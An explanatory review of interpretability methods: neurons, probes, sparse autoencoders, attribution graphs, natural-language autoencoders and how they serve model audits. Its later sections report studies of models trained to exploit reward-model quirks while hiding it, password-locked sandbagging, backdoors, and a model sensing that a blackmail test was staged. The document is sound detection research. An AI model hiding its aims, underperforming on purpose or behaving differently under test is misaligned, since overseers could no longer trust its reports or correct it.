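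The meaning of a direction may also depend on its strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that pushed a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he added it to the activations. He trained the vector to do this, so the result doesn't show that ordinary neurons behave this way. But a neuron's activation also varies in strength, so someone who knows its effect at one strength should check the others.

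A reader needs to know both which inputs make a neuron fire and what the neuron adds to the output. In the loan regression, the column name identifies the input and the coefficient gives its effect on the prediction. Knowing that a neuron promotes "John" helps explain why the model wrote "John", but an inspector who wants to know whether the model is dealing with password cracking also needs to know which inputs make the neuron fire.

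### Predicting a neuron from its description

Goodfire's follow-up study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested descriptions of when neurons fire in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons (the experts) and skips the rest. AI agents experimented on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. The researchers gave these descriptions to another model, which acted as the judge.

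Using a description, the judge could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. This test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. Telling a passage about Colorado from a random one takes a much less exact description than telling it from a passage about Utah. In the more demanding simulation test, the researchers removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with the ones the judge predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the repairable damage. Agents also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

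Most neurons in the study had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others, but Tigges and colleagues say that some are genuinely polysemantic. The descriptions work best for strong activations, so it matters whether weak ones can be ignored. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero for each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated that measurement on 23 models with the same 2.9% limit. Larger models needed a smaller *share* of their neurons but a larger *number*. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number of neurons needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The first figure supports Goodfire's claim that activity is sparse, but someone who wants to explain a prediction has to deal with the second.

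In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai also found that neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet tried this on the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. Goodfire's measurement also left out an expert that is always on. With that expert included and all the neurons ranked together, the same model needed 12% of its neurons, a modest correction to the 7.8% that Goodfire kept. inneratom-ai has not yet tested Cammarata's 90% estimate.

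Weak activations remain a problem for interpretation even if the model usually works without them. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested how easily the texts that activate one neuron can be distinguished from those that activate others. For the strongest activations in Gemma 3 4B, neurons did about as well as features from a second model trained to imitate the neurons' layer. When the sample covered the whole range of activations, neurons did noticeably worse, and a neuron's weaker activations fell into several groups that each made sense separately. Much of the disagreement between older and newer studies may therefore come from the range of activations each one sampled.

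The choice of texts matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that a useful explanation should predict what happens in unfamiliar situations, and calls for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) and patterns that are new to the model when they appear in its prompt. A description that works on ordinary web text may fail in these cases, which would matter most to an inspector looking for hidden misbehaviour.

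### What remains spread out

Even when each neuron has only one meaning, not every concept has its own neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of these neurons stand for related concepts, so the fact is readable but spread across them. Switching off one relevant neuron therefore probably doesn't remove the fact.

Very specific concepts may not have their own neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases. For each phrase, they chose the neuron that best separated texts containing it from other texts, and these neurons scored an average of 0.988, where 1 is perfect. But the chosen neuron's strongest activation almost never occurred at the phrase. With the second model's features, it did for 75.6% of phrases. A high score on a detection test therefore doesn't show that a neuron stands for the thing it detects.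 Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, had matching neurons for 20.1% of the phrases, so some of these concepts may get their own neurons when a model has enough of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku stores the character count differently, as a position on a curve that spans several dimensions.

It is also possible that superposition occurs, but not in neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, where there is much more need for compression, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. The pentagon fits this view because no ReLU acts on its two stored numbers, so they are more like entries in the residual stream than like neurons.

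If Linsefors is right, the interference affects the connections between neurons. The direct connection from one neuron to a later one is the dot product of the first neuron's output vector and the second's input weights. When there are too few dimensions for all these vectors to be perpendicular, unrelated neurons end up connected, like neighbours on the pentagon, which are connected with a strength of 0.31. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such connections *interference weights* when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They note that two components can have a large weight between them even if they never interact on real text. Even someone who knew what every neuron meant would therefore have to run the model on real inputs to find out which connections matter.

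## Recovering learned features with a second model

To look for a concept that has no neuron of its own, a researcher can fit a second model to the network's activations. The simplest is a *linear probe*, a regression like the one for loans, with the activations as its columns and a known label as its outcome. Suppose the question is whether a layer of a language model represents grammatical number. The researcher records the layer's activations, h, on many sentences, labels each subject as singular or plural, and fits

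P(plural) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v · h + b))

If the probe is right about new sentences, the layer contains information about number, and v gives the direction along which to read it. The probe must be tested on new sentences because, with 4,096 columns, one for each neuron in the layer, it can usually fit any labels on 3,000 sentences, including random labels. Barez and colleagues describe a wave of probing studies between 2016 and 2019, which looked for things like syntactic categories and sentence length.

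A probe can only find concepts that somebody thought of and labelled, and it can find the wrong one. If the plural sentences in the sample are longer, for example, the probe may be detecting length. Probes therefore need carefully chosen data. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) include this among the open problems with probes in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, and add that probes detect correlations, not causes.

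The exclusive-or network shows why a probe's accuracy can't establish whether a model uses the information in its activations. Adding a third hidden neuron, h₃ = ReLU(x₁), with an output weight of 0 lets a probe recover x₁ perfectly by reading h₃, but deleting h₃ changes no prediction. Without h₃, the probe fails because (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same activations, even though every prediction still depends on x₁. To find out whether a model uses what a probe reads, a researcher has to change the activations along v and see whether the output changes.

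### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It learns a dictionary of directions and rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from it. The *encoder* computes one number for each entry,

z = ReLU(E · h + b)

where E is a matrix of weights and b a list of biases. The dictionary usually has several times as many entries as h has numbers. The *decoder* then tries to rebuild the activations from the entries' directions d₁, d₂ and so on:

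ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

In the standard version, training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first part is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty that pushes most of the z's to zero, and λ sets its strength. Each direction must have length 1, because otherwise training could double every direction and halve every z, which would halve the penalty without changing ĥ.

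The pentagon, which represents five properties with two numbers, is a small example. If only property 1 is present, the activation h equals d₁, which is (1, 0). Suppose the dictionary contains the five correct arrows and λ is 0.1. There are several ways to describe this activation.

| Description | Squared error | Sum of the z's | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 1 at 0.69 | 0.096 | 0.69 | 0.165 |
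| Entry 1 at 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| Entry 1 at 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.95 | 0.098 |
| Entries 2 and 5, both at 1.62 | 0 | 3.24 | 0.324 |

The last description is exact, but the penalty rules it out because it uses two entries for properties that are absent. The penalty also makes 0.95 slightly better than the true value of 1, a bias called *shrinkage*. Newer designs avoid shrinkage by keeping only the k largest entries for each token, with k typically between 32 and 150, instead of penalising their size.

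The method still goes wrong when properties 1 and 3 occur together. Their arrows add up to 0.62 times d₂, so entry 2 alone rebuilds h exactly, with a loss of 0.06. The true description needs two entries and has a loss of 0.20, so the SAE would indicate property 2, which is absent. The original network confuses the same properties, so the SAE is faithful to the activations, but an inspector would draw a false conclusion about the input.

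In practice nobody knows the directions beforehand, so gradient descent fits the encoder and the dictionary together on a large sample of activations. The resulting dictionary entries are numbered but have no names. Interpretability papers call them "features", though the original model may not use them to make its predictions. A person or another language model then reads the texts that activate an entry most strongly and writes a label for it, so each label depends on both the dictionary and the labeller being right.

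### What the dictionary gets wrong

A reconstruction leaves a remainder, h − ĥ, that none of the dictionary's features account for. One way to measure its importance is to give the original model ĥ in place of h and see how much worse it predicts. According to Sharkey and colleagues, when researchers did this to GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million entries, its loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. Other researchers used a linear model to predict much of the remainder's direction and size from the original activations, so it isn't just random noise. In a regression, a pattern like this in the residuals would suggest that the analyst had chosen the wrong form for the model.

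A larger dictionary leaves a smaller remainder, but its entries become narrower. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, looked for a general "say 'during'" entry in a related kind of second model fitted to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", but no entry was active on all twelve. The larger the dictionary, the fewer of the prompts each entry covered. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. A dictionary with enough entries could reconstruct every example perfectly by giving each one its own entry, but that would explain nothing.

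The penalty can also keep a general entry inactive where it should be active. Suppose "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" are perpendicular directions, each of length 1. On the word "short", the penalty for using two separate entries would be 1 + 1 = 2. A single entry pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same activations with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. So the SAE learns a "short" entry that includes the first letter, and the "starts with S" entry stays inactive on that word. Barez and colleagues use this example to explain *feature absorption*. Someone relying on the "starts with S" label would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the S.

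In a poorly tuned SAE, between 10% and 50% of the dictionary entries may almost never activate. Barez and colleagues also report that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts can find substantially different entries, and that few comparisons between SAE designs have properly allowed for this. SAEs trained on ordinary text generally had no good entry for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat conversations did. If a dictionary listed the network's own basic units, it shouldn't change so much with the random start or the training text.

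These faults show up in practical work. Sharkey and colleagues describe one success, a single entry that tracked a language benchmark's categories more accurately than its official labels, but say that more often no small set of entries captures the concept a user needs. Barez and colleagues say that better scores for reconstruction and sparsity don't reliably make an SAE more useful, and they consider probes a more direct tool when the concept is already known. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs did not reliably help AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model.

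Researchers still use SAEs to explore a model when they don't know what to look for. The June 2026 collection of research updates that includes Ayonrinde and Lindsey's work on the J-lens calls them "a valuable tool". SAEs can be useful for suggesting hypotheses even if they don't provide a reliable inventory of a model's features.

### A missing null model

An analyst who regresses the incomes of 100 people on 50 columns of random numbers will get an R² of about 0.5 on average, even though the columns are unrelated to income. Comparing that score with zero would therefore be misleading. Statisticians instead compare it with the score of a *null model*, which is the score to expect when the predictors and the outcome are unrelated.

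Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. If SAE entries reveal what a network has learned, an SAE fitted to a network that has learned nothing should score much worse. The researchers fitted SAEs to trained Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to versions of them with random weights. Some of these versions were the models before any training. In others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance.

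A language model wrote descriptions of 100 entries sampled from each SAE. It then saw passages with certain tokens marked and judged from each description which markings matched the entry's activity. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped from layer to layer. Measures of reconstruction quality were often similar too.

This is possible because text has structure before any network processes it. Most words are absent from most passages, and a random network gives each word a consistent, if meaningless, pattern of activations. An SAE can recover "the word *Tuesday*" from such a pattern, and the entry will be easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues ran a control that gave every occurrence of a token fresh random numbers as its input, so that no word had a consistent pattern, the scores fell almost to chance. The right baseline was therefore the score for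 an untrained network, not the 50% expected from guessing.

The trained and random networks did differ on one measurement, the variety of tokens that activated each entry. In trained models this variety was greater in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models entries stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. The gap in the description scores was also clearer in small models, and an earlier study of one-layer models had found that such scores distinguished trained from random networks. The test therefore shows that a high average score can come from the text instead of from anything the network learned, but not that SAE entries from trained models are meaningless. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with randomised networks.

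### Attribution graphs

Even a perfect list of entries wouldn't explain how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic therefore fitted a second model to imitate the neurons. A *transcoder* predicts the output of a layer of neurons from the layer's input, using a small number of active features. In their *cross-layer* version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token. Its reconstruction error is 21.7%.

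When the researchers replaced the neurons of a smaller, 18-layer model with such features, the result chose the same next token as the original on only about half of their test prompts. To study one prompt more closely, they add the missing part back in as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, and freeze the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. With those two things fixed, the input to each feature is a weighted sum of the features before it:

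effect of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The arithmetic is the same as in the loan regression, where two missed payments, at 0.70 each, added 1.4 to the score. An *attribution graph* shows these effects as arrows between features. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so a program removes those with little influence on the answer. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

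Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, one path runs from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and another runs from the word "capital" to features that promote the name of some capital. Both lead to features that promote "Austin". A more direct path skips Texas, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a more direct association.

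The graph describes the second model, so the researchers tested the graph by changing activations in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the ones for naming a capital, and Haiku answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital led to answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for an intermediate step about the state, because the prompt still said Dallas. Arora and colleagues also found neurons for such steps in their experiment on the same kind of question.

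Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. Even for those prompts, they say, their account covers only a small fraction of what the model did.

Some failures occur because the method takes the model's attention patterns as given. For example, when asked a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step happens in the attention patterns. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns as well.

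Unusual prompts cause a different problem. When Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capitals, Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. An inspector is likely to care about this kind of prompt, but the second model was trained on little like it.

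A graph can also be wrong about the mechanism even when its reconstruction is good. Ameisen and colleagues made small changes to features and compared the effects in the original model and its stand-in. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over further layers. Labels can be wrong too. In a study of two-digit addition, the researchers sometimes labelled a feature "the sum ends in 5" when it detected one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9. They could catch this mistake by checking all 10,000 such sums, but there is no complete list of the requests a model ought to refuse.

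### Descriptions in words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, also at Anthropic, replaced the dictionary with ordinary language. Their *natural language autoencoder* consists of two language models. One, the *verbaliser*, receives an activation vector h and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the *reconstructor*, sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild h. Training rewards the pair for a small squared error, so the text has to carry information about the activations. The researchers report

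1 − (average ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation vector. This is R² from regression, applied to a whole vector. The finished autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the variation remained unexplained.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. When both models started as plain copies of the model under study, training was unstable and the verbaliser wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained it to imitate summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read the original passages and guessed what a language model would be attending to. That brought the score to 0.3–0.4 before the main training began. It also gave the descriptions a style, and perhaps some assumptions, from Opus rather than from the activations.

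The researchers worried that the two models might develop a private code, with normal-looking text carrying information through word order or odd phrasing. To check, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also tested the descriptions on information they expected the activations to contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation revealed it. Performance improved during training on all five such tests, though sometimes only slightly. On one, the version for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. A language model that only read the conversation would probably do well on these tests too, so the results show that training helps, but not that the descriptions offer anything beyond what the conversation does.

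Editing a description gives more direct evidence. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, changed related words to match, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. In about half the attempts, the second line ended in "mouse" or a rhyme for it. So the description had identified something that influenced the second line, although the edit was too crude to replace the plan cleanly every time.

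The verbaliser's main weakness is that it often makes false claims, and these did not become rarer with training. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that reappeared at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. Removing a true claim tended to hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

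These error rates are all for claims about the text, which a reader can check. A claim that the model suspects or is planning something can't be checked against the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the verbaliser, being a full language model, could make inferences that go beyond what the activation contains. SAE entries largely agreed with the descriptions, but the entries are usually much broader, so agreement doesn't confirm the details. A linear probe has far less capacity to add information that isn't in the activation, but it can detect only the one property it was fitted for.

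### Whether there are nameable features to find

Much of this work assumes that a network's computation breaks down into features that people could name. Critics call the full version of this idea the *strong feature hypothesis*. It holds that everything a network represents is a direction in activation space, and that each of these directions has a meaning a person can understand on its own. If both claims were true, a large enough dictionary with good labels would completely describe the model.

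Critics object that concepts have no natural size. "Dog" could be one entry or a hundred entries for different breeds, and feature splitting suggests that the dictionary's size decides which. The problem is worse for combinations of concepts. Three colours and three shapes need only six entries, with two active for each object, but a dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, can describe every object with a single active entry. This description is sparser, but it loses the fact that red squares and red circles share a colour.

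Another objection is that some quantities make sense only as steps in a procedure. A counter inside a loop isn't a property of the input or the output, so reading the texts that activate it would reveal little. Naming a feature may also only postpone the explanation. Saying "the model recognises Arabic with its Arabic feature" doesn't explain how the model computes that feature, and the explanation must eventually reach something other than another named feature.

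The most serious objection is that a system can behave as if it knows something that no part of it represents. A chess program may choose one move over another because it searched thousands of continuations. It stores the choice somewhere, but may have no component that represents the reason. A model could likewise pursue a goal through many separate tendencies that together serve it, and a search for a "goal" feature would then find nothing.

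The one-layer parity network is a small example of this. Someone could correctly label each of its eight neurons as a count of the bits above some threshold, and none of the labels would mention odd or even numbers. That information is in the output weights, which alternate in sign. The example also suggests a reply to the critics, that the labels were still necessary because a reader can't make sense of the weights without knowing what the neurons compute.

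Defenders can also point to a weaker hypothesis, that *many* important concepts are directions. Sharkey and colleagues think the success of linear probes supports it, as does researchers' ability to change a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. They also report that other studies have refuted the strong version for some models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count, which lies along a curve in six dimensions, doesn't fit a hypothesis about single directions either. Defenders could widen "feature" to include curves, but the more shapes the word covers, the harder it is to say what evidence would count against the hypothesis. The 2026 findings about readable neurons give the second claim some support because they suggest that most of a network's parts can be described briefly. They don't show that these descriptions together explain what the whole network does.

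For many purposes the weak version is enough. The Sacramento experiment only needed Haiku to have some nameable features for Texas and California, not for everything. An inspector who finds a feature for deceiving users, and confirms that it affects the output, has learned something important whatever the rest of the model is like. But some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features and declare it safe if none is dangerous. That would work only if the strong version were true and the dictionary left nothing out.

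## What an audit of learned features can establish

An *audit* checks whether a model relies on something it should not, or would do something it should not. For the three-column loan regression, most of the audit fits on one page. American law forbids lenders to base a decision on an applicant's race, religion, sex or certain other traits, so the auditor checks that none of these is among the columns. The auditor then checks the signs and sizes of the coefficients. Missed payments should raise the estimated risk and years in the job should lower it, and they do. A wrong sign would be a reason to look for errors in the data or overlapping columns.

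The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act also entitles applicants the bank rejects to a statement of specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, "you did not reach the required score" is not specific enough. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives mortgages as an example of a market where rules like this prevent the use of opaque models.

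With a scorecard, the bank can calculate the reasons. Suppose it refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 20%, including this applicant, at 23%. One accepted method is to compare the applicant with the average applicant. Say the average applicant spends 20% of income on debt, has missed 0.5 payments and has been in their job for six years. This applicant has missed 1.5 more payments than average, which adds 0.70 × 1.5 = 1.05 to the score. Spending 10 percentage points more of income on debt adds 0.04 × 10 = 0.40, and the longer time in the job subtracts 0.20. The letter should therefore give missed payments as the main reason, followed by debt, and leave out time in the job.

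Banks also review their models for their own protection. In 2011 two federal regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance that shaped these reviews. It asked banks to show that a model's design made sense, to keep monitoring the model in use, and to compare its predictions with what happened. A reviewer can do most of the monitoring and comparing without knowing what the model's parts mean, but usually needs to know this to judge the design.

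### A forbidden trait built from permitted columns

Suppose a protected trait A is the exclusive-or of two permitted columns, b₁ and b₂, which behave like independent fair coin tosses. In the bank's past data, 5% of people without the trait defaulted, compared with 25% of people with it.

| b₁, b₂ | Trait A | Past default rate | Regression's estimate | Network's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 5% | 15% | 5% |
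| 1, 0 | 1 | 25% | 15% | 25% |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 25% | 15% | 25% |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 5% | 15% | 5% |

An auditor who screens the columns one at a time will pass both, because neither is correlated with the answer on its own, as in the earlier exclusive-or example. A regression on the two columns can at best estimate 15% for everyone, so it approves everyone. A network with the two hidden neurons described earlier can compute A exactly. With the same 20% limit, it refuses every applicant with the trait and approves everyone else.

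The list of columns is still accurate, but it no longer lists the model's features. For the regression to separate the two groups, someone would have to add the product b₁b₂ as a column. The screen would then flag it, because its correlation with A is −0.58. In the network, the neuron h₂ serves the same function but doesn't appear on any list.

The statement of reasons also fails, because b₁ alone can't explain why the bank refused both an applicant with (1, 0) and one with (0, 1). The bank would have approved the first if b₁ had been off, and the second if b₁ had been on. The only reason that holds for both applicants is that exactly one of b₁ and b₂ is on, and that combination is the trait itself.

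Screening pairs of columns would detect the trait in this case, but not a trait that was the parity of ten columns out of 100. Any nine of those ten columns are independent of the trait, so an auditor would have to check groups of ten, of which there are about 17 trillion. The auditor could instead train a second model to predict the trait from all the columns. Success would show that the columns contain the trait, but not that the lending model uses it. Inside the network, a linear probe on h₁ and h₂ recovers A perfectly, whereas the same probe on b₁ and b₂ does no better than guessing.

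The simplest test compares approval rates, which are 0% for people with the trait and 100% for people without it. This doesn't require examining the network's internals, but it does require knowing who has the trait. For most loans other than mortgages, Regulation B generally prohibits lenders from asking applicants about their race.

An exact exclusive-or of two fair coins is a contrived case. Real stand-ins for a protected trait, such as a postcode, usually leave some trace in individual columns, so screening each column will catch many of them. The example matters more for inputs like photographs, where a single column, such as the brightness of one pixel, has no meaning on its own.

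### Race in medical images

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from their scans. Radiologists know of no way to do this by eye. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random member of a group than to a random person outside it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. On data that included images from other hospitals, the networks' AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

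The researchers then looked for the cue that the model used to predict race, but did not find it. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diseases and breast density each scored 0.61. The model could still predict race when the researchers covered parts of the image or filtered out either the fine or the coarse detail. The information seemed to be spread over the whole image at every scale. Reading the list of inputs would not reveal the cue, because each input is the brightness of one pixel.

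These networks were trained to predict race. A network trained to detect disease may or may not use race to do so. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, found that recovering race from such a network's features does not establish that the network uses it. The spare neuron h₃ showed the same weakness in linear probes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, found that networks with more recoverable demographic information tended to have larger gaps in accuracy between groups. This is suggestive, but it is a correlation across models. They also found that corrections that closed the gaps at one hospital often failed at another, so an audit of such a model may not stay valid when the model is used elsewhere.

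Some of the cue that models use to recognize race may come from the x-ray machine rather than the body. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, Lotter (2024) traced part of it to how technicians take and process the images, though nobody has explained all of it. Adjusting for these differences reduced a gap in missed diagnoses.

### Audits with a planted answer

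A language model accepts any text, so it has no list of input columns. Auditors also tend to worry about behaviour that the model shows only in certain situations, such as pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend, rather than about a forbidden trait. Nobody has a list of real cases to test audit methods on, so researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask colleagues to find it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a second model that scores their answers. The researchers wrote documents describing 52 invented quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and trained a language model on the documents. They then trained it to exploit some of the quirks and not to reveal that it was doing so. The model also exploited quirks it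 had seen only in the documents, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models.

Four teams had three days to find the model's hidden aim. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found it. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed. Amodei reports that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. But the comparison doesn't show how much the tools contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data, which contained a description of the model's quirks. With a real hidden aim, the training data may contain no such description.

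Planted behaviour may also be easier to find than behaviour that arises by accident, because narrow finetuning leaves a strong trace in a model's activations. Researchers can detect this trace even on the first few tokens of unrelated text.

The game also included no harmless models, so an auditor who raised the alarm about every model would have done well. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models in a game about sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during a test. A red team prepared five models. It trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and gave the harmless ones distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people then had 160 hours of working time to decide which models were sandbagging. They could read transcripts, vary the prompts and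 apply linear probes for deception, but they couldn't train the models.

The auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly labelled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, one fewer than if they had labelled all five harmless.

The details are more encouraging for internal methods than the score is. The red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's answers, which defeated both transcript reading and prompting. The probes indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tests. But they also flagged harmless models with odd behavior, and the blue team had no good way to tell which flags were correct.

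The most effective method was to train each model on a single correct answer from the test and see whether its score jumped. This restored the sandbaggers' full performance every time. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a jump did not prove that a model had been holding back. A developer who only wants to remove sandbagging could still use the method, since the improvement does no harm.

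Taylor and colleagues warn that one blue team and ten models, counting a practice round, are too few to estimate how often such audits succeed. Their red team could design models specifically to fool the auditors, which is realistic for a dishonest developer but probably too pessimistic for an honest one. The test may also be too optimistic, because the abilities of password-locked models may be easier to elicit than those of models that sandbag in pursuit of their own goals.

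### Written explanations in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Before Anthropic released its language model Claude Opus 4.6, it audited the model with natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into short written descriptions. This time, nobody had planted a problem in the model. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in another language. One prompt that mentioned vodka got a reply in Russian, and still did when "vodka" was changed to "champagne". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such conversations, each with a different language. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the reply long before the model produced any of it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

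This suggested that training had taught the model to guess a user's "real" native language from faint cues. The researchers suspected faulty examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is a good model of how an audit can work, because the final evidence was a set of files that anyone at the company could open, and the finding didn't depend on every sentence of the descriptions being true.

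Another case shows how easily an auditor could read too much into a description. The researchers gave the model a sum with the answer 491 and a calculator tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions referred to deception only when the model answered, not earlier, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch rather than planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported a more ordinary explanation, in which the model had already worked out 491 itself and that result outweighed the tool's.

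The descriptions also give evidence about whether a model can tell that it is being tested. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer named Kyle was about to replace it and was having an affair. It did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning contained no mention that the scenario might be a test, but the descriptions included phrases such as "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

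A claim like that can't be checked directly, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect whether the model classifies a conversation as a possible test, and watched whether the descriptions changed too. They sampled 50 tokens from each conversation and counted the conversation as "aware" if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Such descriptions were more common in tests than in ordinary use, and became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, and both turned out to be about designing tests for AI. These results are decent evidence that the measure tracks something real, but weaker evidence about any single conversation, since one false description in 50 is enough to flag it.

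Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to AI agents and had them investigate the model with the planted aim of pleasing reward models. These agents found the root cause more often than agents with other tools did. They could succeed without the training data, which the human teams had been able to search. This may be the more important result, because an outside auditor is unlikely to get that data.

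### Neurons as detectors

If most neurons have one main function, an auditor might not need a second model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested this on models with public weights. To build a detector for some kind of harmful text, they had an AI agent or a simple similarity search pick neurons based on the passages that activated them most, automatic descriptions, and what the neurons add to the output. The neurons needed no further training or labelled examples.

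These detectors generally outperformed keyword search and similarity search, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So an auditor who already knows what to look for and has examples of it is better off training a classifier. Neurons are more useful when there are no examples yet. They also worked about as well as trained methods for steering, which means adding something to a model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.

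Auditors of a finetuned model have an extra advantage, because they can compare it with the original. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the neuron of the same number in the original, which is possible because finetuning starts from the original's weights. They tested models with *backdoors*, where a trigger in the prompt sets off a planted behaviour, and models that had become harmful in general after training on one narrow kind of bad example. They also tested models that had picked up a trait from another model's outputs, although the text had no visible connection with the trait. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. They also report that finetuning reuses functions the neurons already had. This fits the evidence that finetuning stays close to lazy training, and it would explain why descriptions of the original neurons remain useful after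 finetuning.

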